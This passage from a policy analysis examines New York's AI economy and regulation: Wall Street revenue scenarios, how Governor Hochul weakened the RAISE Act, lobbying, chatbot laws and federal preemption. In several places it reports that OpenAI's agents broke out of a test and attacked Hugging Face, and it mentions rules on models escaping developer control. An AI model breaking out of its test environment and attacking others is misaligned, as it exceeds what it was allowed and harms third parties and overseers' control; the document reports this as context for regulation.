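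Extra profit also produces a much smaller amount of extra tax. Wall Street's profits rose about 30% in 2025, to $65.1 billion, and DiNapoli estimated that the year's bonuses would bring the state $199 million more in income tax than the year before. That is under 0.2% of the $127.5 billion in taxes that New York collected in its last fiscal year, according to Bloomberg Tax's *New York Collects $2.3 Billion More Than Forecast in February* (2026). But bonuses are only one way that Wall Street adds to tax revenue, and DiNapoli credited the stock market and Wall Street profits with lifting collections $2.3 billion above an estimate that Hochul had made two months earlier. For the city, Nahmias (2026), in *Wall Street's record profits boost NYC tax revenues*, reported billions in extra revenue from the largest banks, and New York City Council's *June 2026 Economic and Tax Revenue Forecast* (2026)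 raised its forecast for average annual tax growth from 3.8% to 4.3%. The Council's economists credited higher collections and a better economic outlook, and they saw business investment in AI and technology as one of the things keeping the economy growing.

Jobs are harder to attribute to AI. The city comptroller's office describes hundreds of firms working on applied AI in New York but does not count their employees. When it discusses office space, it groups AI with the rest of technology, and the biggest recent deals it names are those of Bank of America and American Express. The securities industry's revenue has grown without much hiring. Its workforce in the city stayed at about 200,000 in 2025 while profits rose.

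AI may also be removing jobs. In the year to March 2026, unemployment among recent college graduates (7.3%) exceeded that among young adults without a degree (7.1%) for the first time on record. The comptroller's office suspects that AI has replaced some entry-level work but says it can't yet link the trend to AI with certainty. Browne (2026) reports in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* that Hochul has a commission preparing recommendations to protect workers.

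The Wall Street money depends little on what Hochul does about AI because, as Peck observed, national and global markets drive these profits rather than local business and politics. A Manhattan bank earns its fee on an AI company's bonds whether or not the company has filed a safety framework with DIGIT. This removes one reason to fear that the RAISE Act will cost New York its AI revenue, but it also means Hochul can't cite that revenue as proof that safety rules help growth.

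### How the revenue could disappear

Mark Levine, the city comptroller, is less comfortable with the same money. He told reporters in May that Wall Street has prospered partly because "we are financing the AI boom", according to City & State (2026), and he asked what would happen if the bubble burst. His economists modeled five scenarios for the city, adapting four from the forecasting firm Moody's Analytics and adding a harsher one of their own. They compared each with a baseline in which AI raises productivity gradually and the city gains about 52,000 private-sector jobs a year.

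| Scenario | Odds | Private-sector jobs against the baseline | City tax revenue against the baseline, to fiscal 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual gains (the baseline) | 35% | No difference | No difference |
| AI investment collapses | 25% | 135,000 fewer in late 2027 | $9 billion less |
| AI replaces many workers | 20% | 96,000 fewer by 2030 | $5.5 billion less |
| AI raises wages and profits | 15% | 28,000 more by the end of 2030 | $8 billion more |
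| Severe white-collar job losses | 5% | 259,000 fewer in early 2029 | $14 billion less |

The revenue figures cover taxes on income, sales and property deals, but not the property tax. Weighted by the stated odds, they average nearly $3 billion below the baseline. The odds are judgments, and part of the model is already out of date. Even its most optimistic scenario put Wall Street's profits at $57.5 billion in 2026, while DiNapoli's office projected in October that they could pass $90 billion. Higher profits do not make a collapse less likely, and they mean revenue could fall further if one happened.

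The New York City Comptroller concluded that the city should save more of its windfall and build a reserve worth 16% of annual tax revenue. The two main reserve funds together held about half of that. DiNapoli gave similar advice in November, in *DiNapoli urges NYC to build reserves as budget improves* (2026), warning that volatile markets could slow revenue growth. Neither the RAISE Act nor the Binghamton center addresses this risk, because a model can pass every safety test and still earn too little to repay the people who financed it.

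### Four different businesses

Hochul's case is most convincing where it treats AI as several industries. New York can subsidize a materials laboratory in Brooklyn and require OpenAI to file incident reports without contradicting itself. University research gets public computers and an exemption from the RAISE Act. Startups can get tax credits, and few of them train models large enough for the act to cover. Frontier developers get access to New York's customers and skilled workers, and in return must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Data centers face a partial moratorium, which has more to do with electricity than with dangerous models.

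The four are connected, however, because many startups build on frontier developers' models. A rule that delayed a model would also delay those startups. The RAISE Act is unlikely to cause such delays because it mainly requires documents. But a law that let courts restrict a model's deployment, as the RAISE Act 2.0 would, could affect hundreds of small firms that had done nothing wrong.

New York can pause data center construction at home and still tax the bankers who arrange loans for data centers in Texas, but only while other states keep building. In January Hochul spoke of creating "a national model for responsible AI". If enough states copied her moratorium as well as her research center, AI companies would borrow less, and New York would lose some of the revenue that now lets it afford restraint at home.

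## The case that the pursuit of AI money weakens the rules

The main evidence against Hochul's claim that safety and growth support each other is that she signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 only after its sponsors agreed to weaken it. The bill the legislature passed banned companies from releasing models with an unreasonable risk of severe harm. The sponsors agreed to drop that ban and cut the maximum fines by 90%. People who want stricter rules think New York went easy on an industry whose money it wanted.

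The AI money could be of two kinds. Hell Gate's headline referred to what the state might gain, such as taxes and jobs, while most of the reporting on the RAISE Act concerns campaign money spent on donations to Hochul and on advertising against one of the bill's sponsors. A remedy for one may not work for the other, because limits on donations might restrain a governor who is courting donors but would do nothing about one who is afraid of losing an employer.

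### Three lawmakers who want stricter rules

State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, a Queens Democrat, argues from harm to ordinary users. Campbell (2026) reports in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* that Meta's AI platform invented sexual harassment allegations against several state lawmakers, including Gonzalez, in 2024. In an October opinion article, *New York still needs more AI regulation*, Gonzalez (2026) wrote that the legislature had passed bills on chatbots and data centers and that it was up to Governor Hochul to sign them. Hochul signed the children's chatbot bill later that month. Gonzalez said then that AI companies had "profited from rolling out chatbots to underaged consumers", according to BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI*.

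Assemblymember Alex Bores said in the sponsors' announcement of the RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, that the public should be in charge of the future rather than "a handful of AI giants". He blamed industry pressure for Hochul's rewrite of his bill, according to Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*.

State Senator Andrew Gounardes argues from product safety. In *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, Gounardes (2025) asked whether parents would let a child ride in a car with no seatbelt or airbags. The comparison implies that safety rules need not ruin an industry, since carmakers have operated under seatbelt requirements for decades. Gounardes therefore agrees with Hochul that New York can have both safety and growth, but they differ on how much the state should demand. He also accuses the largest companies of putting profits ahead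 of safety.

### Capture or compromise

The term "regulatory capture" usually describes an agency that has dealt with one industry for years. The agency relies on companies for information, its staff may hope to work for them, and its officials gradually come to see problems as the companies do. The term is a slight stretch for a governor editing a bill, since a governor is not a regulator, but the worry is still that the industry's interests have displaced the public's.

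An honest compromise can produce the same text as capture. If companies tell a governor that a key term is too vague, her lawyers agree, and she changes it, the companies gain without having captured her. Knowing who gained from a change is therefore not enough to identify capture. A better test is whether the governor would have made the change if the people asking for it had no donations or jobs to offer.

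Nobody can run that test directly, but the changes offer some clues. An official who acts on a stated reason will tend to change only what that reason covers. Changes that help the industry but aren't explained by the stated reason are more suspicious. It also matters whether the other side got anything in return.

### How the June bill became the December law

The RAISE Act passed the State Senate on 12 June 2025, and Hochul took six months to decide on it. Two technology trade groups, NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, called for a veto, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Alphabet and Meta concentrated their state lobbying on bills like the RAISE Act. The bill's sponsors put the opponents' total spending in the millions.

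Meanwhile, on 29 September, California's governor signed a milder law on the same subject, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which gave Hochul a ready-made alternative. On 9 December she sent lawmakers a "redline", a copy of the bill marked with her proposed changes. A New York governor can negotiate amendments after a bill has passed, but she and lawmakers must agree on them before she signs. According to Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, Hochul had crossed out the entire text and replaced it with language taken almost word for word from California's law.

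The sponsors had ten days and little leverage. New York's legislature last overrode a governor's veto in 2006, so the realistic alternative to a deal was no law. One of Lapowsky's unnamed sources described Hochul's message as "Take it or leave it." Hochul gave some ground and signed on 19 December. Lawmakers then had to pass the replacement, which the Assembly did on 11 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

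The table compares the June bill, Hochul's proposal, and the final law. The June bill is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), and the final law is its *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Details of Hochul's proposal come from Lapowsky and City & State NY's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025).

| Provision | Bill passed in June 2025 | Hochul's December proposal | Final law |
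|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models | No release if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban | No ban |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same as the proposal |
| Smaller models trained on a frontier model's output | In scope above $5 million in computing costs | No such clause | No such clause |
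| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| What triggers a report | An incident, or a reasonable belief that one has happened | A definite incident | An incident, or a reasonable belief that one has happened |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Removing the release ban changed the nature of the law. Under the June bill, a large developer had to put "appropriate safeguards" in place against unreasonable risk, and its safety plan had to describe protections that would work if carried out. The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop breaking the law. The final act requires a company to describe how it handles risks and to do what it described, but sets no minimum for how safe the model must be. It mentions civil penalties but not injunctions.

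The June bill would also have given officials more to check. Developers would have had to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The attorney general could have demanded the full safety plan, with only the redactions that federal law required.

The reduction in fines matters most to smaller companies. For a company with revenue just over $500 million, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from about 2% of annual revenue to 0.2%. For a company as large as Alphabet, even a $30 million fine would have been negligible, and the injunction was the more serious threat.

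The clause on smaller models covered knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a more powerful one. The sponsors wanted to reach companies like China's DeepSeek, which reportedly trained models this way. Leading the Future, a political group backed by AI investors, had argued that laws like the RAISE Act would help China win the AI race. Yet the industry-friendly rewrite deleted the clause. "They just let China off the hook," one of Lapowsky's sources said.

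The final law was also not yet in effect when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The June bill would have taken effect 90 days after becoming law, so if Hochul had signed it unchanged on 19 December, its duties would have begun in mid-March 2026, about four months before the attack. Its definition of an incident included a frontier model acting on its own, other than at a user's request, if the episode gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk. OpenAI could have disputed that evidence, or argued that the law did not reach a research model outside New York. Still, the attack fits the June definition much better than the final one.

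The rewrite weakened parts of the bill but strengthened others. The June bill set the threshold for catastrophe at 100 deaths or serious injuries, and the final law lowers it to more than 50. The final law also covers models that escape their developers' control, requires confidential summaries of the risks of internal use, and requires some reporting from developers with little revenue.

### What the sponsors won back

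Between 9 and 19 December the sponsors won back the 72-hour deadline, the duty to report on a reasonable belief, and a higher fine for repeat violations. They also won small wording changes that require a company to explain "in detail" how it will "handle" risks, where Hochul's draft had "approach". The attorney general can cite these words against a company whose plan contains only generalities.

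The biggest gain was DIGIT, an office that the June bill did not include. That bill relied on the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, which would have had to find the staff. DIGIT can add reporting requirements itself, so the law could become stricter without a new bill.

Gounardes told City & State NY that New York now had "the strongest law in the country", but San Francisco Public Press called the two states' laws almost indistinguishable in their effect. It argued that technology lobbyists had failed to get a single national standard in Washington but got something nearly as good from two Democratic states, where politicians could promote a safety law while pleasing the companies it covered.

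The article is right that New York gave up the provisions that differed most from California's, but "almost indistinguishable" goes too far. A 72-hour deadline is much stricter than a 15-day one, and DIGIT's rule-making power could matter more than either. Lapowsky argued that large developers already had to meet California's requirements, so Hochul's proposal to copy them would mainly have let New York's attorney general punish the same failures.

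### The fundraisers and the governor's reasons

David Dayen, executive editor of the progressive magazine *The American Prospect*, made the strongest public case that money influenced Hochul's rewrite of the RAISE Act. He reported in December 2025 that she had substituted language favored by technology interests that had recently raised money for her. Ron Conway, a venture capitalist who had opposed the bill for months, and Tech:NYC, a trade group, had each held a fundraiser. Tech:NYC had also said it wanted the bill to look more like California's law, which is what Hochul proposed.

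Dayen was writing about the redline, before the sponsors won anything back, so his account is better evidence of what Hochul wanted at the outset than of what ended up in the final law. He also reported that supporters of the bill had held a fundraiser for her, and Lapowsky reported that one held by Bores raised $250,000. Sources suggested to Dayen that Hochul had left the bill on her desk to collect as much as possible from both sides. If so, the money affected the timing, but it can't by itself explain why one side did better. Dayen gave no totals for the industry's events, so his account doesn't show which side gave more.

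Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's, and that Hochul's draft went further than the group had asked. She may have been listening to national companies more than local ones, or wanted New York's law to match California's.

Hochul's spokesperson told Lapowsky that "campaign donations have no impact on government decisions" and that the governor judged bills on their merits. Hochul's official reasons were that the June bill's duties were not specific enough and that leading states should share one standard.

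The objection about specificity has some merit against the release ban. A company would have had to decide before release what counted as an "unreasonable risk," knowing that the attorney general might disagree afterwards. But courts apply similar standards to dangerous products, and Hochul could have asked for the term to be defined instead of having the ban deleted. The objection also doesn't explain why she cut the fines or removed the clause on distillation, which had an exact dollar threshold.

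A desire for uniformity explains the rewrite much better, because a governor who wants California's law will take its fines and omissions as well. But it doesn't explain why the shared standard had to be the lower one. Dayen wrote that California had significantly weakened its own bill, with input from OpenAI and other technology companies. A New York law copied from California's could therefore reflect the industry's influence there even if no one lobbied Hochul.

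Matching California also offered some legal protection. Axios noted that President Trump signed an order aimed at overriding state AI laws about a week before Hochul signed the act. He had announced the order the week of her redline. Some people were already suggesting SB 53 as a model for a national standard, so a New York law that resembled it would be a less obvious target for federal preemption than one that went much further.

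### The campaign against Bores

While Hochul was negotiating, the industry was spending money against one of the people she was negotiating with, Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. In the week of the redline, a super PAC called Think Big released its first attack ad against him. (A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate its spending with a candidate.) The ad claimed that the RAISE Act would "crush innovation, cost New York jobs" and fail to keep people safe.

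Think Big belongs to Leading the Future, a network that had promised to spend $100 million on the midterm elections. Its funders include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Conway, who had raised money for Hochul, also backs the network. Andreessen Horowitz also supports the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group that spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York in 2025. The same investors were paying both to influence the bill and to defeat one of its sponsors.

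Lapowsky suggested that the ad might have been aimed at Hochul as well, since it ran many months before the primary. "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her," said an unnamed person who had reviewed the redline, but this was a guess. The ad alone is unlikely to have caused the redline, since both appeared in the same week, but the network's earlier promise to spend heavily could have worried any politician facing an election.

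The result of Bores's June primary can't explain the December deal, because Hochul had already signed the final text in March. The spending did not stop the RAISE Act from becoming law, and Bores later sponsored the children's chatbot law with Gonzalez. If Leading the Future hoped to scare lawmakers away from AI bills, it failed with Gounardes, who proposed a much tougher one in October 2026.

### Hochul's turn in 2026

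By then Hochul herself was asking for more. Edwards presented Hochul's "kill switch" remarks of 21 September as following California's lead, so here too New York was moving with California, which has the larger industry, rather than ahead of it. Clark (2026), in *AI 'kill switches' and the TERMINATOR Act*, reports that Hochul also introduced Marc Gilman, DIGIT's new deputy director, as the "sheriff of AI street".

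A kill switch would go well beyond the final RAISE Act, which gives the state no power to stop a model on safety grounds. It might also go beyond the June bill, which banned dangerous releases but did not require companies to build in an emergency control. But Hochul commits to very little by exploring the idea. Clark also reported a new bill, the TERMINATOR Act, that would build on the RAISE Act "in several significant ways". The bill is evidence of what some legislators want, but not of whether Hochul would sign it.

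The children's chatbot law, which Hochul signed on 28 October, is firmer evidence. It applies to companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, and bans about a dozen "unsafe" features for users under 18, including encouraging self-harm, pretending to be human and discouraging a child from seeking help from trusted adults. The attorney general can sue, and penalties could include damages, destruction of data and the shutdown of the chatbot, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). From 1 January, New York will have a clearer way to shut down a chatbot that endangers a child than to stop a frontier model that endangers thousands of people.

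The five-year ban on chatbot toys, which she signed on 24 November, is strict but probably carried little political risk. Frontier developers earn most of their money elsewhere, and few voters will demand talking toys. The chatbot law is a better test of whether she is willing to upset the industry, because it covers products that AI companies sell directly to the public.

Gounardes has tried to recover what he lost in 2025. In May 2026 he introduced a bill that would make the state set minimum standards for companies' safety frameworks, and LegiList's *S 10456* (2026) listed it as in committee. The RAISE Act 2.0, which he and Assemblymember Jordan Wright proposed in October, goes further than the June 2025 bill in several respects. Under it, DIGIT could limit the computing power companies use to train models or automate AI research, if necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. Companies would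 assess their risks every 90 days. BKReader reported maximum fines of $1 million a day for a first violation, so ten days of delay could cost as much as the $10 million that Hochul removed.

Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that state-licensed examiners are necessary because the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack got limited access to company information and only a few days for their review. The RAISE Act 2.0 was still in the Senate Rules Committee in early November.

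### The accuracy warnings she vetoed

On 20 November, between the chatbot law and the toy ban, Hochul vetoed a much less demanding bill, which would have required generative AI systems to display a clear notice that their output "may be inaccurate". Gonzalez and Assemblymember Clyde Vanel had introduced it after Meta's AI made up the allegations against them, and the legislature had passed it almost unanimously.

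Hochul objected that the bill covered every generative AI system regardless of context. A warning about accuracy makes little sense on a program that writes fiction or draws pictures, and forcing a company to display one might violate federal free speech protections. Trade groups representing OpenAI, Meta and other companies had lobbied against the bill and raised constitutional objections. Netflix and the Motion Picture Association had lobbied her too, which fits her concern about artistic work.

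The veto is weak evidence that Hochul was protecting AI revenue. ChatGPT already displays such a warning, and adding one to another chatbot would cost almost nothing, so no company would plausibly leave New York over it. The companies may have cared more about the precedent, since one required notice could lead to others. However, courts generally give states more room to require plain factual notices about products than to compel other kinds of speech, and Hochul could have sought an exemption for artistic tools. Vanel told Campbell that he had already worked with the industry to make the wording flexible and hoped to reach a compromise with the governor in 2027.

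### What the order of events can show about motive

Donations alone do not explain the whole record well. Hochul took money from both sides before the RAISE Act deal, and less than a year later, when she had a campaign to fund, she was calling for tighter controls. Lobbying explains the record better, because the companies largely got what they asked for in December 2025 and again in the November veto. But lobbyists also offer arguments, some of them sound, and a governor who accepts a good one is not necessarily doing the companies a favor.

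Legal caution could explain the same two decisions. It explains the chatbot law less well, because banning a chatbot from telling teenagers certain things raises free-speech questions at least as difficult as requiring a one-line warning does. But Hochul's lawyers may have judged that courts would be more forgiving of a law that protects children.

Public opinion could explain the change of direction between December and September, but only combined with public attention. San Francisco Public Press described broad support for AI safety laws while New York was still weakening its own. By the fall of 2026, many more people were paying attention. Snyder said that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had made the dangers of advanced AI almost "a kitchen table discussion", and Hochul was running for reelection. By then, AI agents had also broken out of a test and attacked another company,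 which could reasonably make a governor want stronger rules.

The toy ban came three weeks after the election, so Hochul's interest in AI rules outlasted the campaign. Her veto came four days before the ban. A cynical explanation is that she sides with the industry unless many voters are paying attention. All of these decisions fit that explanation, but they would also fit if she distrusts broad, vaguely worded bills and likes narrow ones about children.

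The evidence is weakest for the motive in Hell Gate's headline. Dayen and Lapowsky covered campaign money and lobbying, but neither reported that Hochul's staff considered tax revenue or office locations when they rewrote the bill. The claim about lost jobs came from the attack ad. Internal drafts and correspondence from Hochul's office dated before 9 December 2025 would be much better evidence, especially if they showed who first suggested using California's text and why.

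The RAISE Act 2.0 may provide another test. If the legislature passes it in 2027, Hochul will face many of the same lobbyists, but without an election for governor that year. She will also have about a year of incident reports from DIGIT, which she lacked in 2025, and California may have a stricter law by then for her to copy.

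## The case that state rules drive AI business away

Business groups and free-market critics think New York asked too much of AI companies in 2025, and some think it still does. They argue that founders and investors can choose among fifty states, so a rule that makes one state more expensive or less predictable will send business to the others. If they are right, Hochul had a sound economic reason to soften the RAISE Act, and the lawmakers who want to toughen it would drive jobs out of the state.

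### The price of compliance

American Innovators Network, a group that Andreessen Horowitz supports, put the case most bluntly in *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, a campaign page that urged readers to demand a veto in 2025. The group claimed that "hundreds of thousands" of New York jobs were at risk but gave no calculation. Its argument about fixed costs is better. Writing safety documents and incident reports takes about as much work at a small company as at a giant one, but the giant can spread the expense over billions of dollars in revenue. The small company may move or never start, so a safety law could leave the largest companies with fewer competitors.

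Just before the bill passed, a City Journal op-ed, *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), had several leading language models read the draft and estimate the hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, also carried the op-ed. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. Estimates from chatbots are weak evidence, and the op-ed took their wide spread as a sign of how unpredictable the law would be.

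Even the top of the range is small for the companies concerned. At $250 an hour, 2,810 hours would cost about $700,000, or 0.14% of revenue for a company just over the final law's $500 million threshold. Funding DIGIT could cost a company about as much as the paperwork. If the office cost $5 million a year and ten large developers shared it equally, each would pay $500,000. A company would be unlikely to leave New York over either sum, even if leaving meant it no longer had to pay.

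Hochul's rewrite resolved most of the objections about startups. The American Innovators Network had complained that the June bill's $100 million threshold counted training costs over a company's whole life, so every startup would eventually cross it. That was exaggerated, because most startups build on other companies' models and never spend nearly that much on training. The group had a stronger objection about distilled models, which the June bill covered starting at $5 million. The final law drops both thresholds, and a startup that trains a frontier model itself now has only the lighter duties.

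Other objections still apply after the amendment. City Journal's writer argued that the danger of homemade weapons comes from access to the materials, and that developers do more good by putting content filters and monitoring around a model than by trying to make the model itself safe. The final law doesn't settle that dispute, although a company can describe filters and monitoring in its safety framework. The American Innovators Network also complained of regulation "based on hypothetical harms", an objection that is harder to defend now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face.

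Some of the companies on which the final law imposes the heaviest duties did not object to it. *The New York Times* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support when Hochul signed it, while also asking for federal legislation. Tech:NYC had welcomed it too. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave money to the network that attacked Alex Bores, which complicates the company's support. Still, a company that publicly supports a law can't easily cite it a year later as the reason for leaving.

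### Uncertainty, and a different New York bill

An unclear rule can trouble a business more than an expensive one, because a company can budget for a known cost. The most detailed such complaint came from the Partnership for New York City, which represents more than 300 companies and investors that support nearly a million jobs in the city. Pena (2026), in *Partnership Testimony on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Consequential Decisions*, presented it to a State Senate committee in January, four weeks after Hochul signed the RAISE Act.

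But Pena was criticizing the NY AI Act, a separate proposal from Kristen Gonzalez and Assemblymember Michaelle Solages. It would regulate companies that develop or use AI for decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and healthcare. According to Lee in *'A Litigation Frenzy'*, companies would have to tell people beforehand and let them opt out or appeal, and people could sue.

Pena objected most to the lawsuits. Early in a case, a court would have to presume that the company had behaved badly and caused the harm, unless the company produced clear and convincing evidence that it had not. Many companies would settle rather than take that risk. Pena also found the coverage too vague. The bill would apply to any tool capable of altering an outcome, so a company that used AI to flag fraud or sort customer complaints might not know whether it had to comply. Covered companies would have to pay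 for regular outside audits, but the bill did not define what passing an audit meant. They would also have to put their reports in a public database, where competitors and hackers could study them.

The RAISE Act has none of these features, so the Partnership's testimony against another bill does not show that the RAISE Act drives business away.

The testimony is more relevant to what New York might do next. The state's banks, insurers, hospitals and hundreds of applied AI firms mostly use models that someone else trained, so a law on AI decisions would affect far more local employers than a law on frontier models does. The proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would also introduce state-licensed examiners, which would raise Pena's question again about what it means to pass.

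Investors have to consider such proposals before they become law, because a venture capitalist who backs a startup in 2027 may not sell the stake until the 2030s. The American Innovators Network made this point when it argued that investors prefer places that balance safety with speed. The amendment did little to ease that concern, since lawmakers proposed a tougher law within a year. But a startup in Texas that sells to New Yorkers may face the same future rules as one in Brooklyn, so an investor who fears those rules has more reason to avoid certain products than to avoid New York startups.

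### The argument for one national standard

In February 2026, Evans (2026), a Republican congressman from Colorado, and Nick Langworthy, a Republican from New York, wrote to the Commerce Department about what they saw as a patchwork of state AI laws. They said states had enacted 145 such laws in 2025, almost 50% more than the year before. They asked the department to include the RAISE Act in a Trump-ordered list of burdensome laws. They complained of "mandatory annual audits" and broad liability, neither of which is in the amended law.

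The count of 145 overstates the patchwork because many of those laws cover narrow matters. *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* (2025), by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, found that only 26 of the laws enacted by then placed broad mandates on private companies. Even fewer address frontier developers, and those laws resemble one another. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a common framework emerging from California's SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

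Similar laws still create duplicate work, but duplication is less serious than contradiction. A company that reports an incident to New York within 72 hours can send California a separate report the same day, well within that state's 15-day limit. The laws would conflict if one state required a company to publish something that another required it to keep secret.

Evans and Langworthy's argument about democracy is stronger. If New York law covers any developer whose model is available in the state, Albany makes rules for companies and customers in other states, whose voters had no say. They called New York a "de facto national regulator", and Hochul has boasted of much the same thing. Support for one national rule extends beyond Republicans and technology investors. Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, signed his state's AI law in 2024 and then asked for a federal law to replace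 such statutes.

Opponents of federal preemption fear that Congress would remove the state rules and put little or nothing in their place. Senator Ted Cruz tried to do nearly that in the summer of 2025 with a moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. The bills of 2026 came much closer to a national standard with real duties.

### The executive order and the courts

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws. A president can't repeal a state's law that way, so he told federal agencies to use the powers they had. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) describes two of the main steps. The attorney general would set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws, and the Commerce Department would publish the list of "onerous" laws to which Evans and Langworthy wanted to add New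 York's. States with laws on that list could lose access to federal broadband money, which S&P Global Market Intelligence put at billions of dollars nationwide.

WLF (2026), a commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation by Andy Jung of the advocacy group TechFreedom, reported on 22 June that only the Justice Department had met its deadline under the order. The Commerce Department's list was more than three months late. That delay also held up the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which was to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models once the list was out. The FCC's step would affect the RAISE Act more directly than any other in the order, because it could displace conflicting state rules on what developers disclose. It would also invite a lawsuit over whether a communications regulator has that power.

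The task force's first fight was in Colorado. Elon Musk's xAI sued on 9 April to stop the state's law on discrimination by AI systems, and the Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) noted that the Colorado law was the only state law Trump's order had singled out. Colorado's attorney general quickly agreed to hold off enforcement. WLF called the outcome a win for the task force and reported that the court then blocked enforcement altogether. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* described a narrower agreement not to enforce the law against xAI until the court had ruled on the company's request for an injunction. Colorado's legislature then moved to replace the law with a milder one.

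xAI's suit against Colorado is a poor guide to what would happen in New York. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026), the Justice Department argued that Colorado's law breached the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by forcing developers to discriminate by race, sex and religion. New York's RAISE Act has no rules on discrimination. A challenger could argue instead that it forces companies to speak by making them publish safety frameworks, though New York could reply that these are factual disclosures about a product.

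Evans and Langworthy relied on another part of the Constitution, the Commerce Clause, as did *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* by Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a firm with an obvious interest in the outcome. The clause gives Congress power over commerce between states, and courts have inferred that a state may not unduly burden that commerce, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. The firm concedes that the Supreme Court narrowed this doctrine in 2023, when it let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. New York can make an argument like California's about models sold to New Yorkers. Its position would be weaker if DIGIT tried to regulate a model that ran only inside a company's offices in California.

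### What Congress could do to the RAISE Act

Only Congress can override all state AI laws. It had not done so by early December 2026, but members of both parties had proposed it.

| Federal action | Stage it had reached | What it could do to the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's executive order | Signed December 2025; the list of state laws was still missing in June 2026 | Lead to a lawsuit or cost the state broadband money, but leave the act in force |
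| Justice Department lawsuits | Department joined the Colorado case in April 2026 | Persuade a court to block all or part of the act |
| Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft | Released March 2026 | Displace state rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk |
| Great American AI Act | Draft released June 2026 | Displace rules on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026; updated summary released in November | Replace the act's main duties with federal ones |
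| Senate negotiators' draft | Reported September 2026 | Override state AI laws and let Washington block unsafe models |

The draft Great American AI Act came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In a question-and-answer sheet, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) said that the draft would "federalize" the RAISE Act along with the California and Illinois measures. The draft would have left states free to regulate how people use AI, but a group of House Democrats working on AI still rejected it as a basis for talks. Anthropic argued that courts should read any preemption narrowly.

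Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier AI, but concluded that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. Obernolte and Trahan then collected comments for seven weeks and narrowed the preemption. Bullock called the resulting FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" (Capitol Releases), though he still wanted some flaws fixed. His change of mind suggests that many safety advocates object more to the terms of preemption than to preemption itself.

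The FRONTIER Act would be stricter than New York's law in several ways, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Large developers would need an annual independent audit, and the very largest would also have to give a licensed outside verifier continuing access to their records. A developer would count as large if it had revenue above $50 million and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years, so the law could cover a company with low revenue relative to its spending. Fines for breaking the reporting and audit duties could reach $1 million per violation per day. A company that filed an incident report ten days late could therefore owe $10 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days, and a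 developer that defied the order could owe up to $10 million per violation per day. New York's law gives nobody the power to suspend a model.

In exchange, states could not impose new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause covers existing laws, but the summary named the RAISE Act as one of its targets. DIGIT would lose most of its work, and the bill would largely block the RAISE Act 2.0. Letitia James could still opt in to receive the federal reports and sue over violations. New York's law on children's chatbots would probably survive, because the bill preserves state laws that protect minors.

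A federal law of this kind would also undercut the case that safety rules drive companies out of New York. If the same duties applied in Texas, a company could not avoid them by moving there.

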